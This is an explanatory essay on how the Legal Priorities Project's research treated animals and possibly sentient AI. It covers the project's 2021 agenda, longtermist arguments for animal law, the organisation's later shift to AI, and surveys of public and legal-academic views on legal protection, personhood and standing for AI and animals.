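# Animals and Digital Minds in the Legal Priorities Project's Research

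## The project, its 2021 agenda and the place of nonhumans in it

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP), founded by researchers from Harvard, was a research organisation that tried to identify the legal questions that matter most for the long-term future and to answer some of them. It is now the Institute for Law & AI, a name it took when it narrowed its work to artificial intelligence. In January 2021 the LPP published a research agenda with ten co-authors, including the philosopher Jeff Sebo. The main chapters dealt largely with dangerous technologies and how institutions make decisions, but the agenda also included questions about animals and about AI systems that might one day feel pleasure or pain. Most legal systems either class such beings as property or do not recognise them at all.

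### How the project began

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out, through evidence and argument, which ways of helping others do the most good.) Schuett announced the organisation in *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project* on 30 August 2020. By then it had nonprofit status in the United States, had received two rounds of funding from the donor Ben Delo, and had run a Harvard seminar and a summer fellowship. Christoph Winter, a law professor at ITAM in Mexico who was also affiliated with Harvard, led the work. The project named him as a founder along with Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett.

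Schuett described two levels of research. At the "meta-level" the team would decide which problems legal scholars ought to work on, and at the "object-level" it would do the legal research on those problems. For *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) studied the LPP from the inside and interviewed 53 people in and around the field. According to Bliss, advocates in this field start from a moral aim, such as raising well-being or reducing suffering. They then compare causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglect (how few people already work on the problem) and tractability (how much difference work could make). They compare strategies only after that, by expected value (the size of each possible effect, weighted by its probability). Lawyers who work for social change seldom choose their work this way. Bliss cites an earlier finding that 14% of public interest law organisations go through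 "extensive" formal decision-making.

The team applied the test in an exchange under the launch post, where a reader had evidently asked about nuclear security. It replied that the topic was a promising candidate but perhaps less neglected than the others, and might go on a list for later exploration.

These criteria do not restrict the comparison to human beings or to the future. On the podcast Hear This Idea, in *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter put prioritising "using first principles and evidence based reasoning" first and the focus on future generations after it. Someone who made the same comparison with a focus on present suffering could plausibly rank factory farming highest, but the LPP chose other priorities because it added longtermism.

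### Longtermism, sentience, persons and standing

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Legal longtermism applies that view to law. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* gives the example of campaigners who could get an animal welfare reform passed in 2025 instead of 2030. The Center would give some weight to the five extra years of relief, but for a longtermist they matter less than whether the reform has lasting effects, for instance by changing how later generations treat animals.

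Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as the suffering of a hen in a battery cage. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, a paper from the project, sets out the usual argument for legally protecting sentient AI. If moral consideration depends on the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and legal consideration depends on moral consideration, then an AI system that could feel would deserve legal protection. Both premises are contestable, and existing law plainly does not follow the second.

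A legal person is a being or body that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Everything else is legally a thing. Sentience is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. A corporation feels nothing, but it is a legal person that can own land, sign contracts and sue, while a hen can feel and is legally a thing that somebody owns.

Standing, the entitlement to have a court hear one's claim, is a separate requirement from legal personhood. Bliss mentions *Juliana v. United States*, a climate case in which a federal appeals court in 2020 dismissed the claims of twenty-one young people. They were all legal persons, but the court held that they lacked standing because it could not give them the remedy they wanted. An animal or an AI system would have to meet both requirements.

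### Three parts, four focus areas

In *Legal Priorities Research*, Winter, Schuett and colleagues divide the agenda into three parts. In the first, they argue that setting priorities among causes is important in legal research and that legal scholars neglect it, and they set out their philosophical foundations and method. The second part covers the project's four focus areas: artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. Its questions are fairly concrete, such as whether European safety rules for AI will spread to other countries, what biology laboratories could learn from how aviation handles accident reports, and whether it does more good to improve the decisions of judges or those of the executive. The third part discusses two cause areas "for further engagement", space governance and animal law.

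That list had changed since the launch. In August 2020 Schuett had named extreme risks from climate change as one of four focus areas, but by January meta-research had replaced climate change. The earlier list did not include animals.

*Legal Priorities Research* endorsed animal law as a subject for longtermists but ranked it second. The phrase "further engagement" seems sincere, since the paper calls the separation between animal law and longtermism "a mistake, in both directions", and two of its co-authors, Andrew Stawasz and Sebo, later argued the point on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law. But the Legal Priorities Project was tiny, with 3.6 full-time researchers according to its report on 2022, and was unlikely to reach the end of its list. Sentient AI is harder to place in this ranking than animals are, because AI was itself a focus area.

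### P-risks

The agenda defines "pleasure risks", or p-risks, as risks where a bad outcome "would prevent pleasure on an astronomical scale", far more than all the pleasure that has existed on Earth so far. This definition helps explain why nonhumans might matter so much to a longtermist.

The wording mirrors that of an older term, "s-risk". The Center on Long-Term Risk's talk *S-risks* (2017) defined this as a risk whose bad outcome would bring about severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Replacing "bring about suffering" with "prevent pleasure" gives the definition of a p-risk. Existential risk, the central concept in the LPP's work, covers human extinction and other permanent losses of a meaningful future.

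Human extinction would count as a p-risk too, if the lost future would have held enough pleasure. The term is more useful for cases without extinction or much suffering. Suppose humanity survives for millions of years in modest comfort, but settles early on laws or habits that rule out ever creating a vast population of happy beings, biological or digital. That outcome could still be a disaster by the agenda's definition, which counts pleasure without specifying whose.

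Whether to accept this depends on an old dispute in ethics. Almost everyone agrees that it is bad to create beings who suffer terribly, but many people deny that it is bad to fail to create beings who would have been happy, since nobody misses out. Someone with that view can take s-risks very seriously and still have little concern about most p-risks. Concern about p-risks therefore requires a stronger premise than concern about s-risks, even though the two definitions look similar.

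### The questions about sentience

In abridged form, the agenda's questions about sentient beings in general were these:

- How can institutions best protect sentience, and what design would that require?
- Can the traditional division into "persons" and "things" protect all sentient beings?
- Is a "Universal Declaration of Sentient Rights" feasible, and what would be in it?
- What should legal institutions do when they are unsure what consciousness is and who has it?
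- How should they trade off very different kinds of interests, held by very different kinds of beings?
- What can animal law teach, given that some animal statutes already define sentience or attribute it?
- How can the "judicial moral circle", meaning the range of beings whose interests judges take into account, come to include all sentient beings for the long term?

Whether the law treats a being as a person or a thing has practical consequences. If an owner starves a dog, the owner commits an offence under an anti-cruelty statute, and a prosecutor can bring charges. But the dog has no claim of its own, so its protection depends on the prosecutor's willingness to act. If the prosecutor has other priorities, usually nobody can go to court on the dog's behalf. An AI system that could suffer would have even less protection, because legislators wrote those statutes for animals.

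A court ruling made Ecuador the first country to recognise legal rights of nonhuman animals. Harvard's Animal Law & Policy Program counted the ruling among that year's signs of progress in its *Year in Review 2021 2022*. The ruling came after the agenda and answers part of its question by showing that a legal system can let an animal hold rights without collapsing. It leaves open the harder part, which concerns *all* sentient beings. A legal system with only two categories has to place a chimpanzee, a shrimp and a possibly sentient computer program in one or the other. One response is to broaden "person" to include them, which is roughly what Sebo has since argued in his own name. Another is to add one or more categories.

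Sentientism has drafted a *Universal Declaration of Sentient Rights*, which rewrites the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to cover every being that can feel. The draft grants equal rights to "all those with equivalent degrees of sentience", so applying it would require measuring degrees of sentience. Nobody can currently do that for a fish and a bee, let alone for a fish and a language model. The draft also addresses its call to action to "every capable being", where the original addressed every individual. This change is sensible, since a hen can hold a right but cannot be expected to promote one, but it means that some beings have rights without duties.

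In the draft's preamble, the peoples of the United Nations have already reaffirmed their faith in the rights of sentient beings, but in the actual Charter they reaffirmed their faith in human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights rested on a commitment that governments had made three years earlier, and they have made no such commitment to sentient beings in general. Drafting the new declaration is easier than putting it into effect, which depends on states and on a way to measure sentience that does not exist.

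The difficulty of measurement leads to the question about uncertainty. An institution deciding whether a being is sentient can make two mistakes. It can protect beings that feel nothing, which wastes money and restricts people for no benefit, or it can deny protection to beings that suffer, possibly in enormous numbers. A court that waits for proof of sentience is in effect treating only the first mistake as important.

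Trade-offs remain even where sentience is certain. Hens have an interest in room to move and people have an interest in cheap eggs, but courts have no common unit for comparing the two. Animal law is at least a place to look for precedent, because legislators have already had to put their views on the minds of other species into writing. The European Union's treaties, for example, recognise animals as sentient beings, but the same article leaves room for religious rites and cultural traditions that harm them. A legal finding that an AI is sentient would therefore probably not settle how the law should treat it.

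### The questions about animals

The agenda's questions about animals were more practical. Do agency regulations, statutes, constitutional provisions or treaties help animals most, and why? How can one country copy what worked in another? Which new cruelty laws, or better enforcement of which existing ones, would reduce suffering most? A treaty may bind many countries but change little on any farm. An agency rule can change conditions within a year, but the next government can undo it, which matters a good deal to a longtermist.

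Another question was how to increase the representation of animals in human political systems. Like animals, the future people who were the LPP's main concern cannot vote, lobby or sue. Bliss calls these future people "silent stakeholders", and reports that eighty-one national constitutions now refer to them and that parliamentarians have formed groups to look after their interests. If a legislature can appoint someone to represent people who do not exist yet, it can also appoint someone to represent animals. In both cases, how to check that the representative is doing the job remains an open problem, because those represented cannot complain.

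On page 115 the agenda turns to wild animals, including the question of how lawyers could use or amend conservation laws, such as the American Endangered Species Act or the CITES convention on trade in endangered species, to take account of the welfare of individual animals as well as the survival of populations. Conservation law exists to keep species from dying out, so the recovery of a wolf population achieves that aim whatever sort of lives the wolves lead, and a squirrel of a common species isn't covered. The agenda also includes the question of how such protections might extend to wild animals that are neither endangered nor threatened.

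Even the existing statutes work only if someone has standing to enforce them in court, and a welfare amendment would do little without a plaintiff. *Animal Welfare Law and Fragile Ecosystems* (2020), a law review article, argues that judges and legislators could make the Endangered Species Act more effective by changing who may sue.

### Incremental or fundamental change

A choice of strategy that has long divided animal lawyers underlies all these questions. Harvard Magazine's *The animal law conundrum* (2016) reports that some lawyers press for stronger anti-cruelty statutes and better basic protections while leaving animals as property, and that others attack the property status itself to win fundamental rights.

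*Legal Priorities Research* describes it as "highly uncertain" whether incremental or fundamental change would do more good for animals, because the answer depends on difficult judgments about both facts and values. It also says the two strategies are probably not mutually exclusive, since some incremental changes might make fundamental ones more feasible, and concludes that the best approach would probably combine them.

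This argument is reasonable but less conclusive than it seems. Longtermism strengthens it somewhat, because if the relief a reform brings within five years counts for relatively little, much of the reform's value lies in what it makes possible afterwards, which is the effect the co-authors had in mind. But the effect could run the other way. A law that gives hens bigger cages may also ease shoppers' consciences and so reduce the pressure to stop treating hens as property. Which of these happens more often is an empirical question about particular reforms, and the right mixture depends on the answer.

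## The case for giving nonhumans priority, and the objections

Two of the agenda's co-authors, Andrew Stawasz and Jeff Sebo, returned in 2022 to its claim that animal law and longtermism should not be separate fields. In June they gave a talk on the subject at the Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law, a conference in Hamburg that the LPP co-organised. In August they published the argument on Verfassungsblog as *Bridging Legal Longtermism and Animal Law* (2022). The post has a disclaimer that the views are theirs alone, although the LPP later counted the post among its own outputs for the year.

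The post argues that animal law matters in itself, because enormous numbers of animals will probably exist in the future, legal institutions treat animals as things, and that treatment will persist unless somebody changes it. It also argues that animal law matters as a means to other longtermist goals, because animal lawyers and legal longtermists face some of the same problems, and the way people treat animals now might affect how they later treat sentient AI. The post is short and asserts some of these premises without much defence. Philosophers who have made the wider case for animals within longtermism supply part of the missing defence.

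### How many animals, and how much each one counts

Stawasz and Sebo put the number of animals alive today at about one sextillion, a 1 followed by 21 zeros. Suppose that the average animal matters only 0.00000001% as much as the average human, which is one ten-billionth. Then

10²¹ animals × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹¹

and the animals together count for as much as 100 billion humans. About 8 billion humans are alive, so on this assumption animals matter roughly twelve times as much as all of humanity.

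The animals' total is proportional to the weight given to each animal. Dividing 8 billion people by a sextillion animals gives a break-even weight of about 8 in a trillion, below which humans count for more in total. At one in a trillion, all the animals on Earth would count for as much as 1 billion people. Nobody knows how to tell whether a worm matters one ten-billionth as much as a person or one trillionth as much, but animals would count for more in total at the first weight and humans at the second.

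Stawasz and Sebo acknowledge that most of the sextillion are microscopic invertebrates such as nematodes. Someone who doubts that nematodes feel anything will probably give them no weight, and must then start the calculation from a much smaller population. Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals* (2025), count only vertebrates, because these may be the only animals that people can currently identify as sentient with any reliability. They estimate about 10¹¹ on land and 10¹⁵ in the oceans.

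| Animals counted | Number | Average weight at which they equal 8 billion humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All animals (Stawasz and Sebo) | 10²¹ | 8 in a trillion |
| All vertebrates (Browning and Veit) | about 10¹⁵ | 8 in a million |
| Land vertebrates only (Browning and Veit) | about 10¹¹ | 8 in a hundred |

The vertebrate figure supports the argument better than the sextillion figure does. For humans to matter more in total, the average fish would have to matter less than about a hundred-thousandth as much as a person, which seems very low for a creature that can feel pain. The question is open if only land vertebrates are counted, since many people would say a chicken or a frog matters less than 8% as much as a person. Browning and Veit think animals would dominate the total unless they were given an extremely low and arguably implausible weight. They also reject the shortcut of weighting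 animals by their number of neurons, and want longtermists to prioritize research on comparing welfare between species.

These figures don't measure what law can change. No statute is likely to do much for nematodes, however many there are. Farming and fishing are more relevant. *Animals and Longtermism* (Horta and Rozas, 2024) cites estimates that people kill over eighty billion land vertebrates and two trillion aquatic ones every year. A longtermist also has to ask whether a legal reform today would change such numbers centuries from now.

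Browning and Veit reject two points made by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who left animals out of his calculations about the far future. Tarsney thought it very unclear whether typical longtermist projects would help or harm animals, and he expected that including animals would change his results by no more than one or two orders of magnitude. But Browning and Veit concede that they have "no simple reply" if people settle other planets without taking animals along, because most of the future's value might then lie in human or digital lives.

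Space settlement is also Stawasz and Sebo's main example. Humans might become a much larger share of all living beings if people spread by building space stations, but if they terraform planets, which means making whole planets habitable, farmed and wild animals could come too. Horta and Rozas fear that terraforming would export the conditions that make many wild lives short and painful, since most young animals in species with many offspring die soon after birth. Nothing on that scale is near, although an Israeli spacecraft carried tardigrades, which are tiny and very hardy invertebrates, towards the Moon in 2019 before crashing. Law could still plausibly make a difference, because states and companies would have to decide how to settle a planet before they did it. The agenda's two subjects "for further engagement", animal law and space governance, are therefore closely connected.

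### Animals as things

Stawasz and Sebo write that legal institutions generally classify animals as "things" with little or no standing or representation. New York's highest court had taken a similar position two months earlier, when it refused to treat Happy, an elephant who had lived in isolation for decades, as a legal person. According to Prall's *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood* (2025), no state high court had decided the question before, although many Western jurists had assumed that animals are property and therefore cannot be persons.

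Some legal scholars think this picture is too simple. Faunalytics' *Animals As Legal ‘Things’* summarises a paper arguing that animals are property but still hold some rights, mostly rights that limit what their owners may do to them. The paper's author adds that one being can be a thing for some legal purposes and a person for others. On this view, reform would add to the rights animals already have. This makes little practical difference as long as only prosecutors can enforce those rights.

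The overlap of the two fields is neglected. Winter and colleagues wrote in the agenda that very few people worked on animal law from a longtermist perspective, or on longtermism from a perspective that included other species. But people sometimes neglect a problem because it is hard. The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group behind Happy's case, also sued on behalf of chimpanzees. LPE Project's *We Treat Animals as Legal Objects* reported that the group had yet to win even though, according to the article, it had much the stronger legal arguments. The LPP's criteria also include tractability, and this record counts against it.

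### Whether extinction risk comes first

Stawasz and Sebo expected longtermists who work on human survival to object that keeping humans alive comes first, for the animals' sake as well, because if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to improve the law for anyone. Stawasz and Sebo agree that protecting humanity's potential in the short term is "a key" to everyone flourishing in the long term. But they reply that history is path dependent, meaning that early choices restrict later ones, and that moral, legal and political progress in the near future is another key. If humanity survives with today's law on animals, that law might last far into the future.

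This argument answers the view that nothing should be spent on animals until the risk of extinction has fallen, but it does not show how to divide a budget. A longtermist could accept the argument and still think a lawyer's next hour would do more good on pandemics, because extinction is permanent, while a lost century of animal law can perhaps be made up.

The objection also has a weak point, because it assumes that a surviving humanity would be good for other beings. Horta and Rozas find little reason to think it highly likely that later generations will be rich and enlightened enough to have no need or wish to harm animals. New technology can benefit people and make things worse for animals, as industrial farming did, and biologists may one day design animals that suffer in ways nobody notices. They add that moral progress depends on people promoting concern for animals, so citing future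 progress as a reason not to promote that concern is self-defeating. This last point goes a little too far, because someone who works on pandemics can reasonably count on animal advocates to continue their work, just as the advocates count on others to prevent pandemics.

Browning and Veit are more accommodating. They allow that putting humans first might turn out to be the best policy for animals too, but only if a comparison that includes animals' interests supports it. They also warn about motivated reasoning, since the people making the comparison are all human. The objection may well be correct, but longtermists have mostly assumed that it is.

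### Whether legal gains would last

Path dependence helps animals only if legal gains endure. The Center for Reducing Suffering argued that the longtermist case for animal advocacy depends partly on whether values will eventually lock in or keep drifting. If they keep drifting, a victory in 2030 may have no effect by 2300. Browning and Veit describe "attractor states", conditions that tend to persist once the world enters them, and think a change in human values towards animals might be one. They acknowledge that attitudes to animals are arguably better than ever, while the treatment of animals worldwide is at its worst. They attribute the deterioration to population growth and the spread of intensive farming, and argue that treatment would be even worse if attitudes had not changed, citing bans on veal crates, sow stalls and battery cages. This is plausible, although nobody can observe what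 would have happened if attitudes had stayed the same.

Law might be a way to make values last. In its review of the Nonhuman Rights Project, Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses charities for donors, thought the case for locking in current values through the courts would be stronger if there were a high risk of society becoming less considerate towards animals. One problem with this reasoning is that current values also permit factory farming.

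Other contributors to the Verfassungsblog debate raised a different problem that applies to legal longtermism in general. Oren Perez noted a tension between long-term commitment mechanisms and the democratic ideal that each generation should make its own choices. The better a mechanism protects animals against later majorities, the less choice it leaves later voters. Daniel Bertram, in *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (2022), asked when a court may legitimately rule on the future, and proposed that it may do so to preserve choice.

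Stawasz and Sebo do not address this, and Bertram's test would give different results for different animal protections. A constitutional ban on animal farming removes an option that future people might want. A rule that delays the release of animals on another planet preserves one, because a later generation can still release the animals but could hardly recapture them all if they had already been released. Longtermists who worry about constraining future generations should therefore find the second kind of law much easier to accept.

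### Problems that the two fields share

Because neither animals nor future people can take part in legal decisions, Stawasz and Sebo think lawyers for the two groups could learn from each other's methods. They also list factory farming, deforestation and the wildlife trade as practices that harm both humans and animals.

So far the law has mostly treated animals and future generations separately. MOTH's *Why doesn't the law care about more-than-human future generations?* describes how courts and treaties that mention future generations nearly always mean future humans. One exception is a 2018 ruling in Colombia, where 25 people aged 7 to 25 had sued government bodies over damage to the Amazon. The Supreme Court recognised the Colombian Amazon as a holder of rights and wrote, in a single sentence, that the protection of fundamental rights extends to other people, to animals and plants, and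 to those not yet born.

Legal longtermists tended to write only about humans. On the day Stawasz and Sebo's post appeared, Verfassungsblog published *In Dubio Pro Futura* (2022) by Christoph Bublitz and the LPP's Christoph Winter. They proposed that when the law leaves a court several acceptable answers, the court should choose "the one most favorable to the future of humanity". In an agenda he co-wrote, Winter had called the separation of the fields a mistake. The rule could be extended to every sentient being with little redrafting, but judges would then have to weigh human interests against those of animals, which the original proposal does not require.

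Those interests often conflict. Horta and Rozas accept that action on climate change seems good for both sides, but they give an unusual reason for worrying about warming, which is that it could open cold regions to vast numbers of small, fast-breeding animals with very bad lives. Deforestation is a harder case because some writers on wild animals believe that suffering outweighs pleasure in nature. Browning and Veit, who doubt this and would rather improve wild lives than prevent them, report that a few of these writers conclude that destroying habitat reduces suffering. Lawyers therefore cannot assume, as Stawasz and Sebo seem to, that saving a forest serves the individual animals in it. There is clearer common ground on factory farming and political representation.

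### From animals to AI

The premise connecting animals with digital minds is that concern for animals could spread. Stawasz and Sebo suggest that the way people treat animals now might help shape how they or their successors treat sentient AI, altered descendants of humans or even extraterrestrials. It might also shape how some of those beings treat people.

MichaelA (2021), in *On the longtermist case for working on farmed animals*, had examined the same idea on the Effective Altruism Forum the year before. He set out the usual argument in four premises, which run roughly as follows:

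1. Most of the happiness and suffering that ever occurs may lie more than a century away, in beings for whom people have little concern by default, such as wild animals on other planets or artificial minds.
2. If so, it could be extremely important to widen people's moral circles to include those beings.
3. It may also be urgent, because advanced AI could lock in whatever values prevail when it arrives.
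4. Bringing farmed animals into the circle, or ending factory farming, makes it likelier that the circle will one day include the others.

He found all four plausible but speculative, and concentrated on the fourth. He thinks a moral circle can grow in one direction without growing in others, so including one group need not bring every excluded group closer to inclusion. Someone may come to care about pigs because they are warm, intelligent and recognisably afraid, but that concern may not extend to a computer program. Even if some concern does carry over, campaigning directly for artificial minds might achieve more. The Center for Reducing Suffering made the related point that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if work designed to help animals soon were also the best work for the long term.

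The term "moral circle" adds to the difficulty because it can refer to what people believe or to what they do. If a parliament declares that animals are sentient but keeps subsidising battery cages, advocates who count declarations will disagree with those who count cages about whether its circle has expanded. Stawasz and Sebo want "moral, legal, and political circle expansion", which distinguishes the law from morality and politics, but they offer no measure of it.

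MichaelA proposed experiments in which researchers show people arguments about one kind of being and then ask them about other kinds. Surveys alone would not settle whether concern for one kind leads to concern for another, since people who care about both pigs and robots may already have been more compassionate in general. In the comments, Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute said that a colleague was already finishing an experiment of this type.

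Browning and Veit give a different reason to expect concern for animals and concern for AI to be connected. If society locks in the principle that only humans matter, it excludes both animals and digital minds, so concern for animals may be necessary for concern about AI even where it isn't enough to produce it. Lawyers should find this argument more promising than one that relies on sympathy spreading from animals to AI. A court that accepts a rabbit's interests as a legal reason has abandoned the rule that only human interests count, however the judge feels about computers. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, likewise find that the prevailing theories of legal personhood shape the debate about AI. But a court could also replace the old rule with one that protects only living creatures, which would help animals but leave AI no better off, or slightly worse off.

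### Two steps

Stawasz and Sebo recommend two kinds of work, one of which is academic. It includes research, teaching, textbooks and fellowships where the two fields meet. Scholars would re-examine concepts such as standing, economic efficiency and universal human rights, and ask which can include beings who take no part in politics. They would also study institutions and ask, for example, how to "treat everyone as property owners rather than as property".

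On policy, Stawasz and Sebo start from partial consideration, because full consideration is out of reach for now. Governments could use fewer animals, and support animals more, as part of their plans for pandemics and climate change. Some already have public offices or citizens' assemblies that consider effects on animals or future generations, and advocates could build on these while they organise a wider movement. Stawasz and Sebo would keep the fields partly independent rather than merge them, and have researchers study how much integration works best.

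These proposals are modest given that a sextillion animals are involved. Their modesty is a strength, because better teaching and a few policies that also help humans would be worth having even if several of the premises were false. But it also means that the proposals do little to show that animals deserve priority over the LPP's other subjects.

### The organisation's turn to AI

In its report on 2022, the Legal Priorities Project instead announced that it would focus more of its research on existential risk, particularly from AI. The team now expected transformative AI to arrive sooner. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made policymakers take the subject seriously, and researchers were starting to agree on useful measures such as safety evaluations. Academics and officials had also become warier of longtermism after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading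 donor to effective altruism. The team expected diminishing returns from further work on general legal protection for future generations, and wondered whether the Hamburg forum had been too broad.

None of these reasons concerns animals directly. But the LPP also ranked existential risk above "other long-term trajectory changes or broad longtermism", and the case for animals falls largely in the second category. Shorter timelines could have supported the opposite choice. If AI may soon lock in human values, as in MichaelA's third premise, there is also little time left to improve them. The LPP's choice makes sense if the greater danger is losing control of AI altogether, because human attitudes to animals or digital minds might then no longer matter much.

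The LPP later narrowed its work to AI and became the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI explains in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* that after exploring problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, the team "became convinced that AI represented the highest-priority legal challenge of our time". It does not seem to have published any rejection of the agenda's questions about nonhumans. A team can think a subject important and still believe it can contribute more elsewhere, so the change is good evidence of how the LPP ranked its options but weak evidence that Stawasz and Sebo were wrong.

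The organisation's turn to AI might have left room for work on sentient AI, but the workstreams it now describes don't include any. A shortage of staff no longer does much to explain this. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the core team grew from 20 to 28 people that year and spending came to $5.1 million. Its American team works on regulatory institutions, computing power and liability, and its European team works on the EU's AI Act. A third team, Legal Frontiers, looks further ahead. Its list of eight possible future subjects includes closing legal loopholes quickly and regulating AI that governments develop, but not AI welfare, the legal status of AI or animals. The main theme for 2026 is "radical optionality", which means keeping policy flexible while the course of AI remains uncertain.

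LawAI's closest work to the agenda's questions is on "law-following AI", which means designing AI agents to obey human laws and legally requiring them to do so. This work deals with the duties of AI systems, whereas the agenda asked about their protection. Funding for research on their protection now comes from elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, invited proposals on digital minds with a deadline of 10 July 2026. The newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026) listed legal and governance frameworks among the subjects Longview was especially keen to support.

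## What the project's surveys found about legal protection for AI and animals

Before the LPP turned to AI, two of its founders, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, studied how much support there was for protecting nonhumans in law. In 2021 they surveyed American adults and, separately, legal academics across the English-speaking world. Both surveys listed sentient AI and animals alongside future generations and several other groups, so the results for these groups can be compared.

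### The survey of American adults

For *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter recruited 1,069 US adults through the representative-sample option on Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Eight failed an attention check (a simple multiplication problem), which left 1,061.

In the first part, respondents rated how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of each of nine groups, and how much it should, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"). "Welfare" covered rights, interests and well-being. The questionnaire described sentient AI as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

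The second part was about personhood and standing. Respondents judged which of the groups include at least some "persons", insofar as the law should protect "persons", and which should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases. They could reject, lean against, lean towards or accept each proposition, or choose another answer such as "it depends" or "insufficient knowledge". Martínez and Winter counted "lean towards" and "accept" as endorsement and reported it as a share of all answers, so if 33% endorsed a proposition, the other 67% did not all oppose it.

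| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans in the country | 61.89 | 93.65 | 90.65% | 90.60% |
| Humans elsewhere | 38.57 | 67.75 | 80.16% | 71.25% |
| Humans in the next 100 years | 34.42 | 70.03 | 64.09% | 43.80% |
| Humans after that | 24.87 | 63.03 | 61.75% | 41.40% |
| The environment | 40.38 | 84.80 | 54.04% | 60.50% |
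| Animals | 40.75 | 73.00 | 48.12% | 47.68% |
| Unions | 50.16 | 67.74 | 74.59% | 82.23% |
| Corporations | 79.70 | 48.05 | 53.99% | 66.67% |
| Sentient AI | 23.78 | 49.95 | 33.39% | 34.87% |

Sentient AI came last in every column except desired protection, where corporations came last. Animals did much better on protection than on legal status. Respondents wanted slightly more legal protection for animals than for people in other countries or future people, but fewer than half thought that any animal should be able to sue. These views roughly follow the model of existing anti-cruelty statutes, but with much more protection.

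The figures in the personhood column may be misleading because many respondents were probably using the word "person" in its everyday sense. Only 54% agreed that some corporations are persons, although corporations are already legal persons. Nearly one in ten did not endorse personhood even for humans in their own country, which suggests that a few percentage points in any of these figures reflect confusion. The question about lawsuits is clearer and probably a better guide to what people wanted.

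### Twice as much protection, or nearly the least

Martínez and Winter interpret these results in two ways. On the first reading, people care less about protecting sentient AI than about protecting other neglected groups, and do not think that the ability to feel is enough for legal status. On the second, people see sentient AI as badly neglected, because they want about twice as much protection for it as they think it has. The average ratio of desired to perceived current protection was significantly higher for AI than for seven of the other eight groups, and similar to the ratio for the eighth, people in the far future.

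The second reading depends heavily on ratios. Raising AI's protection from 5 to 25 gives a ratio of five, while raising animals' protection from 40 to 80 gives a ratio of only two, even though the increase is twice as large. In points, the average gap between current and desired protection was 26 for sentient AI, 32 for animals, 38 for people in the far future and 44 for the environment. Only unions and corporations had smaller gaps than AI. The ratings of current legal protection for sentient AI are also hard to interpret because, as far as anyone knew, no such AI existed. The first reading fits the data better, although an average of 50 is still a good deal of protection for a hypothetical being.

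Respondents also disagreed widely around that average. Martínez and Winter's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 31 points, slightly more than if the answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 100. Many respondents must have wanted very little protection for sentient AI and many others a great deal.

Political views explain part of the variation in answers. Liberals wanted significantly more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did, and were more likely to say that some of it would be persons. The effect on personhood was modest, with each step on a seven-point scale from "strongly conservative" to "strongly liberal" raising the odds of endorsement by about 10%. If a third of centrists endorsed personhood, about 27% of strong conservatives and 40% of strong liberals would.

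Martínez and Winter found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives on the right to sue. They suggest that empathy affects judgments about standing to sue less than judgments about personhood or protection. They may be right, but they could also have missed a small difference. Liberals and conservatives both put sentient AI well below the other neglected groups.

### The survey of legal academics

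The second survey had 516 respondents from leading universities. Riley Harris reports in a summary of the results that 88.6% were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal. Given the political pattern among the lay respondents, this sample should, if anything, have been more supportive of legal protection for AI than a more politically balanced group of legal academics.

Martínez and Winter used the same two ratings from 0 to 100 but split the future into more periods. Winter told Hear This Idea that they asked separately about the next 25 years, 25 to 100 years from now, and everything later. The academics thought that people living more than 100 years from now had about a third of the legal protection they should have, a larger shortfall than for animals or any other group. They also wanted less protection for sentient AI than for animals or the environment.

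On standing, the lay respondents had said who *should* be able to sue, whereas the academics said whether existing law offers a reasonable basis for letting each group sue. A review from the Environmental Law Institute gives most of the academics' results. Of the academics, 74% said there was a reasonable basis for the environment, 68% for people living in the next 100 years, 59% for animals, 51% for people living further in the future, and just over one-third for sentient AI.

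Martínez and Winter noted that this last figure closely matched the 34.87% of lay respondents who would let sentient AI sue, and took this as a sign that lay intuitions align with the law. But the academics were 11 points above the public on animals and 24 points above it on people in the next 100 years. The two questions were also different, so the agreement on AI is probably a coincidence.

A reasonable legal basis also does not mean that a case is likely to succeed. The Environmental Law Institute review suggests that cases on behalf of animals and future generations might succeed more often in future, but it found only a handful of courts that have ever granted standing to future generations.

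Among the academics surveyed, 78% agreed that law has predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future in the area of animal welfare, but only 56% agreed for artificial intelligence, the lowest figure for any of the seven subjects in the review. Climate change had the highest, at 84%. The answers on AI concerned its risks in general, not sentient AI, and in 2021 lawyers had very little AI legislation to judge by. Still, the respondents thought animals the more tractable subject, which is awkward for the LPP's later choice of subject if tractability was one of its criteria.

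### Why only 6% of American law professors chose personhood

Martínez also worked with Kevin Tobia, a law professor at Georgetown, on a broader survey of American law professors. *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?* (Martínez and Tobia, 2023) reports how 512 professors, most of them from fifty highly ranked schools, answered questions of legal theory. The personhood question was almost the same as the one put to the public, but only 6.5% of the professors endorsed personhood for any "artificially intelligent beings", and 85.7% rejected it.

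| Group | US adults | US law professors | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 33.4% | 6.5% | 5.1 |
| Humans in the far future | 61.8% | 34.5% | 1.8 |
| Animals | 48.1% | 30.5% | 1.6 |
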